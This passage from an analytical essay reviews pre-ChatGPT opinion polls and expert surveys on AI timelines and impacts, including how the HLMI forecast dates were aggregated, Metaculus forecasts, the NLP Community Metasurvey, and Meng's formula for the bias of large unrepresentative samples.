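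Pessimism about jobs was also much older than the current interest in AI. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. Among those given no time frame, 27% agreed, 49% disagreed and 24% didn't know. Others were randomly assigned a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, and 52% to 54% of each group disagreed. People were probably not thinking of machines that steadily take over more work, since they would then have been more pessimistic about the next 50 years than the next 10.

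GovAI's *Trend across time* compares these results with eight surveys that the US National Science Foundation ran between 1983 and 2003, which asked about "computers and factory automation". About the same share of Americans disagreed in those surveys. The share who agreed fell by 12 percentage points between 2003 and 2018, and the share who didn't know rose by 18. The change of wording and the move from telephone to web could explain some of these changes. Believing that machines destroy jobs is poor evidence that someone foresaw an AI revolution, because much of the public had believed the same about ordinary computers.

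The share of pessimists also depends on the question. In another 2018 Brookings poll listed by AI Impacts, 38% of 1,535 respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, 12% that it would create jobs and 13% that it would have no effect. More than a third chose none of these. In the same poll, 34% expected AI to make their lives easier and 13% expected it to make them harder.

The widest survey of expectations about daily life came a year before ChatGPT. Between 19 November and 3 December 2021, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 19,504 people under 75 in 28 countries for the World Economic Forum. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that, on average across the countries, 60% agreed that AI products and services would "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years, and 49% agreed that they had already done so over the previous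 three to five. Respondents were also given a list of 13 areas of life and asked which ones they expected AI to change most. The last column below shows the share who chose none.

| Country | Will profoundly change my daily life | Already has | No listed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80% | 73% | 2% |
| South Korea | 76% | 62% | 10% |
| India | 74% | 67% | 6% |
| South Africa | 72% | 56% | 3% |
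| Japan | 53% | 30% | 29% |
| United States | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Britain | 46% | 33% | 24% |
| France | 45% | 32% | 27% |
| Germany | 44% | 31% | 28% |
| Canada | 44% | 32% | 18% |
| Average of 28 countries | 60% | 49% | 13% |

In the United States, Britain and Canada, fewer than half expected a profound change within five years. The differences among the three countries are too small to be meaningful, since each sample had about 1,000 people and Ipsos puts the precision at plus or minus 3.5 points.

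The 60% average represents neither the world's population nor a typical country. It gives every country equal weight, so Belgium counts as much as India, according to Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022). Ipsos also warns that its online samples in 12 of the countries, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa, were more urban, more educated or richer than the population. The average share expecting a profound change was 70% in those 12 countries and 52% in the other 16, where Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75.

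Skewed samples probably explain part of that gap. Across all the countries, 68% of people with a high level of education expected a profound change, compared with 53% of those with a low level, so a sample with too many graduates will give too high a figure. But skewed samples can't easily explain the whole gap, because South Korea's sample counts as representative and 76% of its respondents expected a profound change. Another possible explanation is that people in fast-growing economies had seen technology change their lives more in the preceding years and expected that to continue.

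### Hopes and fears

Few of those who expected great change were sure it would be good. Zhang and Dafoe asked their 2018 respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could one day exist and to judge its long-run effect on humanity. Only 5% said it would be extremely good and 21% said good on balance. Another 21% expected a neutral result, 22% said bad on balance, 12% said extremely bad, possibly including human extinction, and 18% didn't know. Pessimists therefore outnumbered optimists by 34% to 26%, but no answer drew a quarter of respondents. Respondents were also split on whether to build such machines, with 31% in favour, 27% against and the rest neutral or unsure.

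The same people did not treat AI as an urgent danger. Among the 15 global risks, they rated harm from AI within ten years, like harm from synthetic biology, as relatively unlikely and relatively mild. That is hard to reconcile with even odds of HLMI by 2028 and with the one in eight who feared the very worst from it. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents may have expected the harm to come some years after HLMI. Another possibility is that respondents hadn't connected the two questions, one of which came at the start of the survey and the other much later.

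In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults more directly about their feelings. They came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, which makes this the best sample among the polls described here. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% were equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was higher among Republicans (45%) than Democrats (31%), and among people without a degree (40%) than graduates (32%).

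These figures measure whether people welcomed AI and are weak evidence of how much they expected from it. SF Magazine's *The gradual acceptance of AI* reproduces the question, which described AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". The wording presupposed the increased use of AI, and respondents could say only how they felt about it. They had no option for being neither excited nor concerned. A person who thought AI would make little difference could skip the question or choose "equally concerned and excited", so some of the 45% may have been indifferent.

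Rainie and colleagues asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI, or more excited than concerned, to explain why in their own words. Of the more concerned, 19% mentioned job losses and 16% mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking. Another 12% feared losing human connections and qualities, 8% feared that people would misuse AI, and 8% feared that it would become too powerful. Smaller groups worried about its errors or about relying on it too much. Of the more excited, 31% said AI could make life and society better, 13% said it would save time, 10% saw it as inevitable progress, and 7% wanted it to take over tedious tasks. About a fifth of each group wrote nothing.

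Some of these people clearly expected a transformation. One woman in her thirties wrote that AI programs "will have massive impacts to our daily life" and help to solve climate change. But few people gave such answers. About 3% of all adults named AI's growing power as a worry unprompted, and about 7% named jobs. Both figures are low partly because the question was open-ended. When Gallup offered people a ready-made answer about job losses, nearly three-quarters chose it.

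Reactions to uses of AI varied with how much control people thought they would lose. In the same survey, Rainie and colleagues found that 57% would be excited about AI that did household chores and 46% about AI that did repetitive tasks at work. Only 9% would be excited about AI that knew their thoughts or made important decisions for them. People were almost evenly split on AI that could diagnose medical problems, with 40% excited and 35% concerned.

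### What people meant by "profoundly change"

In these polls, 76% of Americans agreed that AI would fundamentally change life, and an average of 60% of respondents across countries expected it to change life profoundly within five years. These results could mean that most people already expected an AI revolution, or only that they agreed with a vague statement about smart devices. The wording of the questions gives some support to both interpretations.

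The sceptic's best evidence is that 49% told Ipsos AI had already profoundly changed their daily lives. In the years before the survey, ordinary people mostly encountered AI in things like film recommendations, automatic translation, photo tagging and smart speakers. Anyone who considered that a profound change may have expected only more of the same. Ipsos doesn't report how many people both reported a profound change and expected one. The averages imply that at least 11% of respondents expected a profound change without having noticed one already, and the true share could be far higher. The gap between the two answers was only 3 points in Mexico but 23 in Japan, so respondents in some countries expected a future much like the recent past, while those in others expected something quite different.

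Many respondents were also unsure what they were being asked about. On average across countries, only half of respondents told Ipsos they knew which types of products and services use AI, and only 39% of Americans did. An experiment in the GovAI survey suggests that some people who thought they knew would have been wrong. Zhang and Dafoe showed people ten technologies that use AI or machine learning and asked which ones used AI. Most picked virtual assistants and robots designed for social interaction, but most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. Many Americans asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence" were probably thinking of virtual assistants or robots.

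Ipsos and Gallup also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to inflate agreement. This can't have produced the whole result, because only 39% of people in the average country agreed with another Ipsos statement, that AI products made them nervous.

Another possible explanation for the 49% is that respondents meant "profoundly" seriously. Smartphones and their services changed how hundreds of millions of people shop, travel and talk to one another, especially in countries where few had owned a computer. Respondents who credited AI with those changes were wrong about the cause, or at least exaggerated AI's role. But if they expected AI to do as much again, they were expecting something close to the scale of the internet, which would count as a revolution.

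The people who disagreed with the Ipsos statement are also hard to classify, because it concerned only "my daily life" over the next three to five years. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2040, or to transform other people's jobs but not their own retirement, could truthfully disagree. In the United States 46% agreed, but 74% named at least one area of life that they expected AI to change most for them and their family. At least 28% of Americans therefore expected some change but did not agree that it would be profound. Americans seemed to expect convenience more than upheaval, since the areas they named most often were shopping (31%) and transport (29%), followed by education and employment (27% each).

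The HLMI question is better evidence that people expected a revolution, because "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" clearly describes more than a smart speaker. Respondents who read that definition and still gave HLMI even odds by 2028 accepted that an enormous change might come soon. But they may not have believed it firmly, given the pull of the middle option, AI's low ranking among global risks, and job forecasts that were the same over 10 and 50 years. Most had probably never considered the question before the survey, and an opinion formed in a few seconds may not affect how people save, study or vote.

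None of these questions asked people to compare AI with the internet or the Industrial Revolution, so the share who expected change on that scale is unknown. But before ChatGPT, about three-quarters of Americans agreed that AI would fundamentally change work and life within a decade. When asked for a probability, most thought it was at least a serious possibility that machines would outperform the typical worker by 2028. The polls are much weaker evidence that most people had a definite AI revolution in mind, or had thought about what it would mean for their own lives.

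## What AI researchers and forecasters expected, 2016 to 2022

Public polls from these years suggest that many people thought machines might soon do almost any job. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016, 2019 and 2022 put the date decades later, at about 2060 each time. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers publish forecasts, the expected date for a more modest kind of AI changed much more, from 2050 in early 2020 to 2028 by October 2022.

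### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

All three surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covers the survey of May and June 2016. Zhang and colleagues ran GovAI's survey in autumn 2019, then sent some people a corrected questionnaire in March 2020 because a technical error had removed some questions. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey, with almost identical questions, between 12 June and 3 August 2022, closing it about four months before ChatGPT came out. The table also uses later figures from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' list of timeline surveys.

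| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 | about 4,271 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) | 738 (17%) |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 289 | 461 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2039 | 2029 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | not listed | 2119 | 2288 |

Not every respondent forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), mainly because some skipped the forecasts and, in the AI Impacts surveys, each person saw only a random selection of the questions. Some sources give 2059 for the 2019 or the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally reported a wait of 36.6 years, or 2059, while the later paper gives 2060. This one-year difference is much smaller than the disagreements among respondents.

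Enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) dominated some earlier polls but probably not these samples. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's subject, and respondents closely resembled a random sample of non-respondents in citations and seniority. In 2019, respondents had somewhat less influential publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. In both years, respondents may still have differed from non-respondents in their opinions about the future.

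Deep learning, the training of large layered networks on data, advanced rapidly between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. OpenAI's GPT-3 was writing fluent prose by 2020, and its DALL-E 2 was making pictures from written descriptions by April 2022. Yet the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year. AI Impacts first described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

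Someone who had correctly foreseen in 2016 how fast AI would advance by 2022 would have had no reason to change the date, so a steady date doesn't prove that researchers ignored AI's progress. The surveys do suggest that progress had not, on the whole, gone faster than researchers expected. The year for a 10% chance even moved back, from 2025 to 2029.

The respondents were also largely different people. The 4,271 researchers contacted in 2022 came from a random half of the conferences' authors, which implies a field of at least 8,500, about five times the number contacted in 2016, so most of them can't have received the earlier survey. Newcomers may have held different views that happened to average out at the same date. Surveying the same people again would help show whether they did, but GovAI's panel of 49 was too small to settle this. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had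 completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, to compare their answers over time, but its first report on the 2022 survey gives no results from that comparison.

Forecasts of narrower achievements changed more, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. Zhang and colleagues found that the forecast dates for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier between 2016 and 2019. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for instance, moved from 2059 to 2034. The dates moved earlier even though the 2019 respondents had to forecast when someone would achieve each milestone and announce it, while the 2016 respondents had to forecast only when it would be feasible. Grace and colleagues compared their own later surveys with the 2016 survey and found that the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. The two teams combined the answers differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues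 also found no significant correlation between people's milestone forecasts and their HLMI forecasts.

### What researchers thought HLMI would do

Most researchers expected enormous change if HLMI arrived. In 2022, AI Impacts asked how likely machine intelligence was to dramatically speed up technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten", in the years after HLMI. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, the same as in 2016. A tenfold speed-up would be a revolution on any of the scales discussed so far. The typical respondent therefore expected an AI revolution, but probably not before the second half of the century.

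Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' attitudes to the risks of AI changed, although the dates they forecast did not. The median probability of an extremely good outcome for humanity was 20% in 2016 and 2019 but only 10% in 2022. For an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, it was 5%, then 2%, then 5% again. Respondents in 2022 disagreed sharply about that risk, with a quarter giving such an outcome no chance and 48% giving it at least a 10% chance. The share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Grace and colleagues also cite a separate 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% of whom thought an AI-caused catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible this century.

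### How hundreds of forecasts become one date

"A 50% chance by 2060" is easy to mistake for the date that the typical researcher named. AI Impacts calculated it in four steps:

1. Each person supplies three pairs of numbers, each linking a year to a probability. Half of the respondents fill in the years, using three blanks that the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) labels "small chance (10%)", "even chance (50%)" and "high chance (90%)", and the other half fill in the probabilities.
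2. The researchers clean the data. They discard impossible answers, such as a probability that HLMI has arrived that falls as time passes. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the latest year that anyone else had given.
3. They fit a curve to each person's three points. It shows the probability, in that person's view, that HLMI will exist by each future year. They use a gamma curve, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%. Two numbers, its shape and its scale, determine how it rises, and a computer chooses the pair that brings the curve closest to the three points.
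4. They average the heights of all the curves, year by year. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that HLMI will exist within *t* years, the combined probability for *N* people is *F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*). The published date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%.

Suppose that three invented respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, take the survey in 2022. Ana gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, Ben by 2083 and Chloe by 2150. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each thinks that HLMI, if it hasn't yet arrived, is equally likely to arrive in any given year. This produces the simplest gamma curve. If someone's 50% date is *m* years away, the probability they give HLMI of arriving within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). *m* is 8 for Ana, 61 for Ben and 128 for Chloe.

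| Chance that HLMI exists by | 2030 | 2060 | 2100 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Ben | 9% | 35% | 59% | 77% |
| Chloe | 4% | 19% | 34% | 50% |
| Average | 21% | 50% | 64% | 76% |

The survey would report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, a year that none of the three people named. Ana is nearly certain that HLMI will exist by then, and Chloe thinks it very unlikely. A headline that called 2060 "the median forecast" would be misleading, because 2060 is the median of the combined curve, while the median of the three people's dates is 2083.

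The average curve doesn't reach 90% until about 2280 because Chloe's rises so slowly. The 90% date in the real 2022 survey was 2288, probably also mainly because of the most doubtful respondents.

For the GovAI survey, Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's scale numbers, then drew one curve from those two medians. In the invented example, this would reproduce Ben's curve and give 2083. With hundreds of real respondents, the choice of method made much less difference to the 50% date. Applying GovAI's method to the 2016 answers gives 2058 instead of 2061. It did make the curve steeper, with a later start and an earlier finish. The dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were only 80 years apart in the 2019 survey and 259 years apart in the 2022 survey, but the difference in method probably explains much of that change, so researchers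 may not have become less certain in between.

Every version of the method also assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. No gamma curve can represent the view of a researcher who thinks there is a one in five chance that HLMI will never arrive.

### Where the researchers disagreed

Respondents also disagreed very widely with one another. In 2016 the combined forecast of those who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The gap between people educated in China (28 years) and the United States (76 years) was slightly larger. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. In GovAI's 2019 survey, the Asian-educated group again expected HLMI sooner, with waits about 49% shorter than those of the North American group.

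The regional groups disagreed far less about the near future. In 2016, both expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in just over ten years, but their forecasts for the automation of every occupation were 64 years apart.

### All tasks or all jobs

Whether the surveys asked about HLMI (every task) or full automation of labour (every occupation) changed the forecast dates more than six years of progress did. In 2016, respondents gave full automation a 50% chance by 2138, 77 years later than HLMI. In 2022, they gave it a 50% chance by 2164, 104 years later than HLMI.

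Each respondent was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so mostly different people answered them. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap, which must come largely from the questions.

The occupations in the full automation question produced some inconsistent forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answers of respondents asked to name years gave AI research a 50% chance of being automated within 50 years, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 40, even though a machine that does every task better than people must also do AI research better. These respondents also put the full automation of all occupations at 90 years, ten years before their date for an occupation they had picked as likely to be among the last automated.

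The HLMI question's instruction to assume no major disruption to science can hardly be the main cause of a gap of 77 to 104 years, because researchers would have to think such disruption extremely likely. It seems more plausible that naming a surgeon or a scientist made people think of particular obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. If so, it is still unclear which date was better considered, because thinking about real jobs might correct a careless answer or make people too confident that their own work is hard to automate.

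### Asking for years or for probabilities

The other feature was the format of the question. Some respondents were asked for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it would be reached by a fixed year. A person with consistent beliefs should give compatible answers to both. In 2016, the answers matched for truck driving but differed more for more distant milestones. The table shows the median answers.

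| Milestone | Wait until a 50% chance | Chance by a fixed year |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% within 10 years |
| Surgeon | 30 years | 20% within 20 years, 50% within 50 |
| HLMI | 40 years | 30% within 40 years |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 10% within 50 years |
| Full automation of labour | 90 years | 3% within 50 years |

For the job of AI researcher, respondents who filled in years gave a 50% chance of automation within 50 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave 10%. In GovAI's 2019 survey, respondents who filled in years gave HLMI dates 57% closer to the present than the others did. (The HLMI row uses 40 years rather than 50 because of a typo in the 2016 questionnaire, which AI Impacts kept in 2022 so that the surveys would match.)

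The two question formats produced different dates, so researchers evidently did not have a precise one in mind. The published figure of about 2060 is a compromise between the earlier and later answers. Comparisons over time are more reliable, because AI Impacts split its respondents between the same two formats in 2016 and 2022, and any bias from the format should have affected both surveys about equally. The surveys are therefore better evidence that opinion had barely changed than that the typical researcher expected HLMI in 2060.

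### Why the public's dates were earlier

In a 2018 GovAI poll, American adults' combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2026, compared with the researchers' date of 2061. But the poll used a lower bar for HLMI, requiring only that machines beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks.

GovAI's survey of researchers a year later helps to show how much that matters, because it used nearly the same definition. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The researchers still said 2060. The remaining difference could be important, because the public was asked about the median adult, who can't perform surgery or translate Czech. A machine could beat that adult at these tasks long before it could beat a working surgeon or translator.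 But probably few members of the public read the definition so literally.

Toby Walsh's 2017 survey avoids the problem of definitions because he asked everyone the same question about HLMI. His non-expert readers' date for a 50% chance was still 22 years earlier than his AI researchers'. For a 10% chance, the readers' date was 2026, compared with 2035 for the AI researchers and 2033 for the roboticists. These dates are approximate because, according to AI Impacts, people chose from a short list of years that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options. But this imprecision is too small to explain a gap of about 20 years.

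Experts seem to have given similar dates for human-level AI even when the definition was less demanding. Walsh's AI researchers gave 2061 for machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. The conference authors surveyed in 2016 gave the same year for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave dates 40 years apart for a low and a high threshold, but they saw both and could compare them. People who see only one definition may overlook its details and give a date for their own idea of "human-level AI".

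The question's format can't explain the gap either. Zhang and Dafoe gave the public fixed years and asked for probabilities, a format that makes researchers' dates later. The gap would have been wider if the researchers had answered only in that format.

The definition therefore probably explains a few years of the 35-year gap, perhaps more if many people took "median human" literally. Walsh's gap of about 20 years is the best estimate of the real difference, although his readers had chosen to read about AI. Knowledge of computing may not explain the difference, because in GovAI's 2018 poll, people with degrees in computer science or engineering were nearly as likely as everyone else to expect HLMI by 2028. Either publishing machine learning research makes people cautious in a way that a degree doesn't, or web panels attract people who give high probabilities whatever they have studied.

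### Metaculus before ChatGPT

Anyone can join Metaculus and revise a forecast at any time, so it records changes of opinion between surveys. It had two questions about AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the easier one, on "weak" AGI. A single system must pass several tests that a typical college graduate could easily pass, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, the SAT, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain how it works.

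This is much easier to achieve than HLMI. A commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported the combined forecast as of that April. That comment and other reports from the time give a rough history of the question.

| Date of the forecast | Expected year of weak AGI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
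| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| Later in April 2022 | 2033 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |

The date fell by 18 years in roughly the first half of 2020, rose by 15 over the next fourteen months and then fell again by 19. The first fall came around the time OpenAI published GPT-3, which may have caused it. In another comment in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a reader asked whether the later rise was a reaction to the absence of GPT-4.

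Commentators linked the April 2022 drop to three results from the preceding weeks. DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed much larger ones because it had trained on more text. Google had announced PaLM, a very large language model, and OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could both chat and play video games. One participant moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato. They had already expected AI to master the individual tests, but the Metaculus question required one system to pass all of them, and they had doubted that anyone would bother to build it.

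These results can't explain the whole decline. A commenter in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* thought the decline had begun in December 2021, before any of these results appeared, and could find no event that month to explain it.

Some of the movement may have come from a change in who was forecasting. About 60 people joined the question within a few days in April 2022, increasing the number of forecasters by about a fifth, to roughly 360. The commenter who noticed this suspected that excitement about the new results on LessWrong and a popular blog had drawn them in. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner than the existing forecasters, the combined date could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus attracted people who liked forecasting, and its AGI questions attracted those among them who were following AI, so the forecasters were not a sample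 of the public. They were also not selected like those in a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose organisers recruited specialists and people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

On 31 October 2022, the forecast on the harder Metaculus question, about a fuller kind of AGI, was 2040. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a date 20 years later, 2060, though again for a different milestone, HLMI. They still gave that date even though the survey began on 12 June, when Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato were all public. The researchers may have become more cautious in the preceding years and then reacted to these models, since no one had surveyed the same population just before the models appeared. But their answers show no change like the one on Metaculus that spring.

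## Why online communities were a poor guide to "most people"

People who follow AI closely learn what others expect from it through colleagues, forums and social media, and rarely from polls. They may then make claims about "most people". About six months before ChatGPT came out, the organisers of a survey asked AI researchers for their own opinions and for a guess at everyone else's, which allows a direct test of such impressions.

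### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran from May to June 2022. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group, about 5% of its 6,323 members. The published results cover only those 327.

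Respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each statement. They had no neutral option, though they could reply that they knew too little or that the question made no sense. After each block of statements, they answered the meta-questions by guessing what share of the target group would agree, choosing from five bands between 0–20% and 80–100%. Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the midpoint of its band and compared the average guess with the share who actually agreed.

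| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will practically solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of models) | 88% | 65% |
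| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Keeping authors anonymous during review justifies limits on sharing their papers | 63% | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The widest gap in the survey was about scaling, which means giving existing methods more computing power and data. The statement allowed for any resources that could exist this century. Respondents thought their colleagues were split almost evenly on it, but five in six rejected it. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what researchers in the field believed.

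Only 5% of the target group replied, so the sample could itself be skewed. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. But the skew would have to be extreme to explain the result on scaling. If 47% of the 6,323 researchers agreed with the statement but only 17% of respondents did, then those who agreed must have been less than a quarter as likely to reply as those who disagreed. The surplus of Americans probably raised the 17% figure, since 61% of them thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans, and people who thought so were also keener on scaling. The surplus of academics may have lowered it.

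The guesses are harder to interpret. Someone with no idea what colleagues think will probably choose 40–60%, and every average guess in the table is between 47% and 65%. Michael and colleagues mention this pull towards the middle as a possible explanation. Part of the 30-point gap on scaling may therefore reflect ignorance of colleagues' views rather than a firm but false belief about them. The pull towards the middle also makes the accurate guesses less impressive. Respondents were almost exactly right about the split over language understanding, which Michael and colleagues take as a sign that the field knew the question was controversial, but people guessing blindly would have been right too.

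Respondents did not know what their colleagues thought, even though 96% had attended an ACL event in the previous three years. Those who were completely confident in their guesses missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

### What the same researchers expected from AI

Among respondents, 73% agreed that automation from AI could plausibly lead to social change this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A smaller majority, 58%, wanted NLP researchers to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its benefits and risks a significant priority, and 57% thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Just over a third (36%) thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

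"Plausible" is a weak word. When Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the survey, summarised the results on LessWrong in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a reader commented that some people call anything with a 1% chance plausible. The 73% had accepted that a revolution was possible, but they didn't necessarily expect one. The 36% figure for catastrophe, by contrast, probably understates how many were seriously worried about harm from AI, because some respondents told the organisers that they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war.

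Michael and colleagues also asked NLP specialists about an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half from their peak. Just before ChatGPT appeared, about 30% expected one within ten years and 62% within thirty. A winter would not necessarily mean that the technology had failed, since a few companies might come to monopolise progress or NLP might be absorbed into the rest of AI.

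Another reader of Bowman's summary wrote that they would have expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously and more to believe in scaling. One comment proves little, but this reader had misjudged a few thousand people who publish often, and someone guessing what 260 million American adults think has much less evidence to work from.

### How a slightly unusual crowd misleads

Forum users might reply that their impressions come from thousands of people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why numbers alone don't help. He derived a formula for the error of a sample average, meaning the average in the sample minus the true average in the population:

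error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how divided the population is. If a share *p* of people hold an opinion, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when opinion splits evenly and zero when everyone agrees. The data defect correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and holding the opinion. It is positive when people who hold the opinion are more likely than others to be in the sample, so the sample overstates how common the opinion is.

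To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be 1 for people who hold the opinion and 0 for everyone else. The error equals the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by the average of *R*, which is *f*. The covariance is the correlation *ρ* multiplied by the standard deviations of *R* and *G*, which are √(*f*(1 − *f*)) and *σ*. So the error is *ρ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × *σ* / *f*, which simplifies to Meng's formula. The formula is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as people report their opinions truthfully.

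Imagine a forum with 5,000 users in a country of 260 million adults, half of whom expect an AI revolution. Suppose the correlation between using the forum and expecting a revolution is 0.001.

- The forum's share of the population, *f*, is 5,000 / 260,000,000, or about 0.0000192, so √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 228.
- Opinion splits evenly, so *σ* is 0.5.
- The error is 0.001 × 228 × 0.5, or about 0.114.

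About 61% of the forum's users would expect a revolution, 11.4 percentage points more than in the country as a whole. The usual margin of error for 5,000 people is 1.4 points, so a poll of all 5,000 users would look precise but miss by eight times its margin. A random sample of *n* adults typically misses by *σ*/√*n*, which equals 11.4 points when *n* is about 19, so polling about 19 adults picked at random would be as accurate as polling the whole forum.

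The correlation in this example would be only about 0.0044 even if all 5,000 users expected a revolution, so a correlation of 0.001 isn't negligible. It means that about 24 of every million adults who expect a revolution join the forum, compared with 15 of every million other adults. People who expect one are then 1.6 times as likely to join, which would be a modest imbalance for a forum about technology.

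Recruiting more users of the same kind would make people more confident in a wrong answer. If the forum grew to 50,000 people with the same imbalance in who joined, 61% of users would still expect a revolution, but the apparent margin of error would shrink to 0.4 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains why it is hard to accept that a very large sample can be inaccurate. A sample covering 99% of the population would have almost no error even if it were somewhat biased, so it seems that accuracy should improve steadily as a sample grows towards that size. Real samples rarely get close enough to 99% for this to help. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05 between being in the sample and the answer given, a sample of half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no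 more accurate than a random sample of 400.

Nobody can calculate the data defect correlation from the sample alone, because the sample includes no one who didn't take part, so the value of 0.001 is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate the correlation after an election, when the result is known. Meng compared a large survey of voters with the result of the 2016 American presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, which means his supporters were less likely to appear among those who reported a preference. With that correlation, reports from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

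### Vaccination surveys that missed by 17 points

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared two large online surveys of American adults with COVID-19 vaccination counts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled from state and local agencies. Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Household Pulse about 75,000. By May 2021, Delphi-Facebook overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points, and the Household Pulse overstated it by 14.

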